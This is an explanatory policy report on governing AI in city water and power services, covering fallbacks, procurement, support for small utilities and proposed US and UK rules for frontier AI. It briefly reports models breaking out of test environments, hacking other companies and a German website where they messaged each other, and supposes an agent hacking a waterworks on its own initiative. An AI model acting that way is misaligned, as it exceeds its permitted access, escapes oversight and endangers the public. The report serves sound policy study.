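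*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) describes four levels of autonomy for a city's AI. At the first level, AI supplies measurements and people do everything else. At the second, it proposes options and a person chooses. At the third, it handles routine work and people deal with exceptions. At the fourth, it tries out new policies and people review the results. Mushkani advises starting at a low level and moving up gradually. The paper is mainly conceptual, but a utility could use the levels to specify what the AI may do after a successful trial.

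Trials are poor at finding rare failures. If an AI system produces a dangerous pump plan on one day in 1,000, a trial lasting a year has a 69% chance of seeing none:

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

Running the AI system on ten years of past records in a simulator would have about a 97% chance of exposing at least one dangerous plan. The simulator is necessary because the AI's decisions would have changed the tank's level from what was recorded. The records may still not include a heatwave as bad as the next one, and the result applies only to the model version the utility tested.

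Amsterdam's experience shows why a live trial is worthwhile after laboratory tests. The city spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Its developers found and reduced a bias against foreign nationals and men. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and it did not reduce the number of investigations. Amsterdam dropped it, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city lost the money it had spent, but it did not have to correct thousands of faulty decisions later.

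### Limits that software cannot override

A physical limit works whatever the software does. Suppose a town normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine to each litre of water, and the legal maximum is 4. If the town installs a dosing pump that cannot deliver more than 3 at the normal flow, neither a hacker nor an AI model that makes a mistake can poison the supply by turning up the dose.

This protection fails, though, if the flow of water falls by half while the dosing pump runs at full speed, because the concentration then doubles to 6. The town therefore also needs a switch that shuts off the dosing pump when the flow drops. Neither device prevents the pump from adding too little chlorine to kill germs, so someone still has to test the water.

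Limits like these raise daily running costs because they rule out some cheap ways to operate the equipment. In the hypothetical town whose AI emptied the water tank, the emergency reserve added about $6,600 a year to the electricity bill, which seems good value.

Industrial plants often put their safety limits in separate controllers. These are also computers, so attackers may be able to reprogram them, which they can't do to a mechanical relief valve. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Each controller had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed it. The attackers' code caused a fault and the controllers shut the plant down, so nobody was hurt.

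CISA's guidance is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for physical equipment. This advice still looks right a year later, even though models have improved greatly. A safety system has to work in rare cases, and a good average score is little evidence that it will.

### Running the service without AI

The guidance tells operators to make sure any process run by AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. For example, a utility might switch back whenever the AI's forecast misses actual demand by more than 20%. The utility should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

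Real attacks provide fairly good evidence that fallbacks work. In Ukraine, the attackers disabled the companies' remote-control equipment, so some substations needed staff on site for months, but customers had their power back the same day. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating, according to Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska. In both cases the equipment could run without the network the attackers had broken. Equipment that had come to depend on a remote AI model for every decision would be much harder to recover.

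Staff need to practise the written procedure, because skills fade and valves seize up. The hypothetical city with 60 pumping stations needs ten people on duty to run them by hand, so a 24-hour drill takes 240 hours of work. At $50 an hour, four drills a year would cost $48,000, compared with $30 million to rebuild a lost fallback. The drills should include a winter night in bad weather, since staff who can manage in mild weather may not manage then.

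Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training for essential jobs could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent AI automation is close. Neighbouring cities could share a reserve of trained people, which would cost each city less than keeping its own. But if the cities use the same AI supplier, a fault there could mean they all need the reserve at once.

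A second AI supplier is another fallback, but its value is easy to overestimate. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable on one day in 1,000. If their outages are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If 30% of each supplier's outages come from a cloud company that hosts both, both will be down about once in nine years. That is still much better than relying on one supplier, which would be down about once in less than three years. An old automatic controller that doesn't need the cloud may give more protection for less money.

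### When the city checks itself

A city government that buys AI for its own traffic lights or water department often has to oversee that AI too. Xu, Seto and Weng point out in *The invisible gap* that this dual role makes it less clear who is responsible. A mayor who has promised shorter journeys from a new traffic system has little reason to look hard for its faults. A department that finds one may have to ask its own city government to switch off a popular service.

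Xu and colleagues divide the security of urban AI into two connected parts. Algorithmic accountability means that outsiders can inspect an automated decision and hold someone responsible for it, while infrastructure security means that the service withstands failures and attacks. A city can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, the pump schedule that emptied the tank could have been fully documented, published and open to challenge, and the water would still have run out.

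The UN guide by Koseki and colleagues is meant to help local authorities decide whether and where AI is appropriate. It lists risks and related questions for each stage of a system's life, from framing through design, implementation and deployment to maintenance. On strategy, it recommends starting from local conditions, building staff skills, developing new regulatory tools and working across sectors and departments. The guide predates ChatGPT, so it has little on models that suppliers can change suddenly. Its advice on staff skills is still relevant, because the right to question suppliers is of little use to a city whose staff can't understand the answers.

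#### Registers and audits

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in September 2020. The entries explain in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. Cath and Jansen, who study digital government, argued in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers covered only a limited number of systems and could encourage "ethics theater". Evidence on whether the registers have prevented a bad decision is hard to find. They do at least tell residents and journalists about systems they may not otherwise have known to question.

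For infrastructure, a more useful register would record each system's model, cloud host and maintenance contractor, to show how many services could fail together. Making this information public would also help attackers choose targets, so a city could publish what each system does and share the technical details only with its emergency planners and regulators.

New York City's rules for hiring software show that an audit requirement can be weakly enforced. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at 391 employers and found that 18 had published such a summary. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so some of the others may have had no duty to publish. The city's enforcement agency reviewed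 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. An auditor who does not answer to the city seems well worth having, especially for systems the city runs itself.

#### Purchase conditions and the right to leave

In 2020, Amsterdam wrote standard contract terms that let the city obtain information about an algorithm and have it audited. The EU's model clauses for buying AI later built on them. Smaller places can reuse such work. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and its members share contract templates and a standard fact sheet that suppliers fill in about their AI. A large AI company may accept a form that hundreds of public bodies use, even though a town of 5,000 can hardly negotiate with it alone.

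CISA's guidance lists what infrastructure owners should ask of suppliers:

- Where do the AI models in the product come from, and where do they run?
- Will the supplier warn its customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action?
- May the supplier train its models on the utility's operating data?
- Can the operator turn the AI features off?

In 2020, after protests about surveillance, San Diego's mayor ordered the cameras on the city's "smart" streetlights switched off. The cameras shared a power supply with the lamps, so the city could not turn them off without leaving the streets dark. The supplier cut off access to the footage instead. A legal right to end a contract would not have solved this problem, because the obstacle was the wiring.

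Besides a date on which payments stop, a useful right to leave should therefore give the city ownership of its settings and operating records, copies in a form another supplier can read, and enough time to change over. The city should also try the change once while it is still on good terms with the supplier. These conditions will probably raise the price, because a supplier's income is less certain when customers can leave easily.

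### Help for small utilities

Most of these measures require engineers, lawyers and a budget. Roughly 97% of America's 152,000 public water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural systems usually have no security experts on staff.

The programme he describes, the Water Watch Center, began in August 2026 as a joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and a group from the hacker conference DEF CON. It pays security companies to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and to advise the utilities' staff. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that 13 companies are giving Texas water systems free security and AI tools in a six-month federal pilot called Project Watershed 250. The pilot started on 31 August, and the White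 House plans to use lessons from it when considering other states.

The consultancy Accenture, the security company Dragos and the training organisation SANS put $10 million into a foundation in October. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation will give up to 500 utilities tools, installation and training. If it reaches all 500, that is an average of $20,000 each, a significant sum for a village water utility. But even if all 500 were water utilities, they would make up only about 1% of the roughly 50,000 American water systems that supply homes all year.

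AI developers mostly help by offering access to their models. OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives local governments, water systems and electricity providers access to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). StateScoop reports that Anthropic has committed up to $15 million in Claude credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. Anthropic's earlier Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations a model for finding software flaws, then added about 150 more organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*.

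In October Anthropic added a programme for operational technology. It provides models, engineers and research on attackers to 11 partner companies that already protect or equip utilities. Working through them is sensible because a town with no security staff has nobody to use a powerful model. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing.

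#### What has the help achieved?

Reports on these programmes so far mainly cover what they have given away. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic says it has supplied models and support to more than half of the American states. Project Glasswing's partners found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) concluded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That judgement is fairly credible because a company has little reason to understate its own success.

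Someone still has to confirm and fix each flaw that AI finds. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that operators often cannot take control systems offline to install a fix, so known flaws can stay open for years. If a plant can fix ten flaws during its annual shutdown and AI finds 50 a year, the backlog grows by 40 a year. AI would help this plant more by picking the ten most dangerous flaws, or by showing which ones attackers already cannot reach because the network is isolated. Sabin reports that it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without interrupting service.

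Federal support for utilities has been uneven. S&P Global reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools. But the government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would lead this work, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making the resilience of physical services a central aim of American AI security policy. The coalition's members sell industrial security products and would benefit, but the argument fits the evidence from Ukraine and Poland.

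In the Carnegie Endowment's *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies apply established resilience standards to AI now. They argue that the current AI boom can cover the cost. This is plausible for AI companies and large power companies, but less so for rural waterworks, which receive little of the boom's money unless a government or a supplier passes some on.

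The best-measured success in this area did not involve advanced AI. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 control screens for American water systems that anyone with a web browser could view. On 40 of them, anyone could have operated the equipment without a password. Censys told the Environmental Protection Agency and the software's maker, who contacted the owners. By May 2025 fewer than 6% of the screens were still exposed.

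This worked because Censys identified the exact devices, a single manufacturer could reach most of the owners, and the fix was cheap. The new programmes could measure their results in the same way, by counting exposed controllers before and after. Programmes with more applicants than places could choose the first utilities by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. The work has to continue, since attackers found more than 100 other exposed systems in July 2026.

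## What new rules are proposed for AI developers and governments?

Most of the new proposals target the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. They could make it harder for attackers to get a dangerous model, and some would let a government stop such a model. They would do much less to help a city whose utility mismanages its pumps using an ordinary model, and almost nothing about lost office jobs.

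Three bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table compares them with a voluntary American agreement and a British plan for an international agreement.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main content | Enforcement |
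|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Introduced in July, revision outlined in November | Independent organisations check advanced models, with no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator could refuse approval |
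| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies test models against federal standards | The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and violators would face civil penalties |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September | Companies set up safety teams, hire outside auditors and involve their boards | None, because it is voluntary |
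| Manchester Compact | British aim for 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | None so far |

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revision. Democrats will control the next House, which should help, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

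### What do experts expect to work?

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 of 303 invited experts rated 27 possible measures for AI developers by how well they thought each would reduce four risks, including the disruption of critical sectors.

The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information most highly. Between 70% and 91% thought this measure would be effective, depending on the risk, so at least 70% expected it to reduce disruption of critical sectors. The ranges were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. The order of these three measures means little, because even a random sample of 76 answers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

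The choice of experts also limits the result. About 29 of them specialised in AI safety, but only about eight in critical infrastructure, and only six worked in industry. The people who would run a power grid or an AI company under these rules therefore had little influence on the scores. The experts also rated only measures for developers, so they did not consider measures for utilities, such as a manual fallback.

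Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well by companies and overseen by a competent regulator. Because these assumptions set aside most of the difficulty of putting the measures into practice, the survey is weak evidence of how much any of them would actually reduce risk, though it is decent evidence of which ones experts find promising.

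Lawmakers have since adopted much of the list. Laws in the EU and California require the largest developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, and New York's law will do the same from January. Lawmakers have made less progress on outside audits. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases, but none of these laws generally requires it.

The new American bills also revive two older ideas, licensing in the MONITOR Act and liability in the SAFE draft. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing, but a consensus later formed around published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency in the same period.

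### Testing and audits before release

A tester can try to make a model break into a simulated power plant or help a beginner do so. If the model succeeds, its developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before criminals can use it. Such testing works best for dangers that come from the model itself, and tests at an AI company would not reveal local faults, such as a level sensor in a particular town that is about to stick.

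Under the SAFE draft, government staff would do the testing, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, whereas competing verifiers could. But verifiers that depend on developers for business may be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

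The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the government's testing centre, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep pace. If five developers each released six models a year and a team of ten needed four weeks to test each one, CAISI would need about 25 testers. Hiring that many is affordable, but AI companies compete for the same people.

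The SAFE draft would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. When she announced the outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. A check just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

### Approval and emergency shutdown

Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a developer has to wait for permission to release a model, so a slow or undecided regulator delays the release. The delay protects infrastructure if the model would mainly help attackers, but it is a drawback if the model would have helped defenders find flaws first. Hashim and colleagues note that the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

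Licensing does not affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and it does little to stop a utility from using a safe model badly.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down after release, according to Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), who introduced it with a Republican colleague in July. This could stop a model that had begun to attack other computers. But if 200 utilities ran their pumps with that model, a government-ordered shutdown would cause a common-cause failure by taking it away from all of them at once. A regulator could reduce this danger by slowing the model first or giving utilities notice, but only a tested fallback would remove it.

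### Incident reports

Reports are valuable because many places can share the same flaw. If 100 utilities use the same model and a flaw in it empties a tank at each of them about once every ten years, a tank will run dry somewhere about every five weeks. A utility that knew only about its own empty tank would put it down to bad luck, but someone who received all the reports would notice the pattern within months and could warn the others.

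The experts in the survey compared incident reporting with aviation and wanted reports to include near misses, although one warned that regulators could receive too many to handle. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act went some way towards including them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, did not require anyone to have been harmed.

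AI companies do not always disclose incidents voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that company officials knew of the incident for weeks but kept it quiet.

The federal bills would not necessarily get the empty tanks reported, because they mainly cover developers. The developer may never learn that a tank ran dry, and the utility may not realise that the model was at fault. Reporting would work much better if operators also had to name the model involved.

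### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million a year in expected damage, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. But installing it saves the developer money only if the developer would have to pay for the disaster.

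This incentive fails if the company cannot pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion gains only $10 million a year from the safeguard and would still leave it out. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, because an insurer covering the full $10 billion should charge a company with the safeguard about $50 million less.

Insurers may not want to cover these risks. They normally rely on most customers avoiding a loss in any given year, but one flawed model could cause losses in hundreds of cities on the same day. They also have little history to base prices on. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required many cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, which are among the attacks cities fear most. The United States solved a similar problem for nuclear power by requiring each plant to buy private insurance and the whole industry to share larger losses,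 up to a limit. Something like that might work for a handful of rich AI developers.

The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would seem to cover an agent that hacks a waterworks on its own initiative, but probably not a model that does so at a criminal's direction, since somebody intended that attack. A pump controller that acts on false readings from a bad sensor falls somewhere between these examples, and courts could take years to settle such cases.

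The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harm would give developers a reason to meet their other duties, but that no workable legal standard exists yet. If victims must prove carelessness, the AI company will hold most of the evidence they need. But if developers must pay regardless of fault, they may refuse to serve hospitals and utilities.

### Limits on the pace of development

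Slower AI progress would give defenders more time. For example, a utility might need two years to replace its old controllers. At the doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about 34-fold over those two years. At half that rate, it would grow about sixfold.

The SAFE draft is the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under it, CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the law passed, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately,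 which partly makes up for the delay.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that in September senators did not expect this bill or two other AI bills to advance.

Critics of pace limits object that foreign developers would catch up. Supporters can reply that American companies still build the strongest models, so a limit would delay the most dangerous abilities until somebody else reached them. The delay could be short, since the best open-weight models are only months behind in cyber ability. A limit in one country therefore seems useful mainly if other countries join it, or if defenders get a lot done in the extra months.

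### An international agreement

On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented this as urgent. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the position to negotiate the Manchester Compact.

Shared rules would make it harder for a developer to move to a country with weaker ones. Through shared incident reports, a city could also learn about a flaw first seen in another country. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind members. ENIKOS (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight schedule as obstacles. The most likely result is probably a statement of principles that each government interprets for itself.

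Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is waiting because a medium-sized country has limited power over American and Chinese developers. That is a good reason to leave model training to an international agreement, but not to delay rules on how British utilities use AI, which Britain can set alone.

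Independent checks rely on methods that are still immature. The AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (2026).

### Should rules cover models or their uses?

The main argument for regulating AI models is that a regulator can monitor five developers far more easily than 50,000 waterworks, and a safeguard built into a model protects all its users. The usual objection is that the same model can be harmless in a library and dangerous in a control room, so a rule on the model will be either too strict for the library or too weak for the control room.

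The original FRONTIER Act covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and generally left the deployment and use of AI to the states, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured it. This division is sensible if the states act, but Montana dropped its proposed requirements for human control and yearly testing.

A computing threshold also misses smaller models. The British attacks of late 2026 often involved cheap open models, many of which may fall below the threshold. Supporters can answer that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, so testing them gives early warning of what smaller ones will soon be able to do.

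### National or state rules?

The technology industry wants one national rulebook because following 50 different ones is expensive. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA. The group estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of growth and provides little information about compliance costs.

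Defenders of state laws fear that a weak national law would replace stronger protections. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an early draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

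All three current proposals would let stronger state laws stand. Companies can fairly object that this leaves them with the patchwork they have now. The objection is stronger for small firms, since one that sells pump software in 20 states would have to deal with different rules on use. But the duties fall mostly on a few very large developers, which can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

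### Voluntary or mandatory duties?

Six companies signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services host many models, did not sign. Stan (2026) reports the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

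Speed is the best argument for the accord. Its first deadlines come about three months after the signing, whereas most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after a law passes, which may never happen. Companies can also change a voluntary standard quickly when they learn it doesn't work.

The disadvantage is that a company can ignore the accord without paying a fine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also rated companies' internal measures as less effective without independent oversight. By that standard, the outside auditor is the most valuable part of the accord, though its value depends on whether it can publish unfavorable findings.

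Not all AI companies resist regulation, but they have an interest in keeping it mild. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release. The piece illustrates why lawmakers should hear from more than the companies they regulate.

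### Restrict open models or strengthen defences?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Some surveyed experts therefore wanted restrictions on open models above a certain level of risk. One measure the experts rated was staged release. The developer first offers the model over the internet, where it can still cut off access, and publishes the weights only if no serious harm appears.

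Opponents reply that defenders need open models too. A water utility with an isolated control network may want a model that runs on its own computers, and an open one is the obvious choice. American restrictions would also miss much of the danger, because the strongest foreign open-weight model did far better than the strongest American one in the Frenos tests of attack planning.

Relying on defence also has a weakness, because the small utilities that most need it often cannot afford to fix the flaws that AI finds. Restrictions on the most capable models can give these utilities some months, but that time helps little unless someone uses it to take controllers off the public internet, which would help against weak and strong models alike. If money is limited, there is a strong case for funding those repairs first, since they work even if every attempt to restrict models fails.

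### Which proposals address which risks?

| Risk | Proposals that could help | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure | Testing, approval, pace limits | Open models already in circulation and poorly protected equipment |
| AI running equipment badly | Incident reports, liability | Bad sensors, untrained staff and missing fallbacks |
| Failure of a shared model or supplier | Incident reports, in part | Nobody would have to count how many cities share a model, and a forced shutdown could cause the failure |
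| Data centres straining the grid | None of these; grid regulators are writing connection standards instead | Local water use |
| Loss of office jobs | None, except that pace limits might slow it | Lost tax revenue and retraining |
| False information | Testing, if it measures persuasion | Fakes made with older or open models |
| Faulty automated decisions | None of the federal bills; state rules on use could help | Appeals and repayment for the people harmed |
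| Gradual loss of human control | The SAFE draft's oversight powers, the Manchester Compact | Everyday decisions to rely on AI |
| Takeover by an AI system | Testing, approval, shutdown powers, pace limits, the Manchester Compact | Developers in countries that do not take part |
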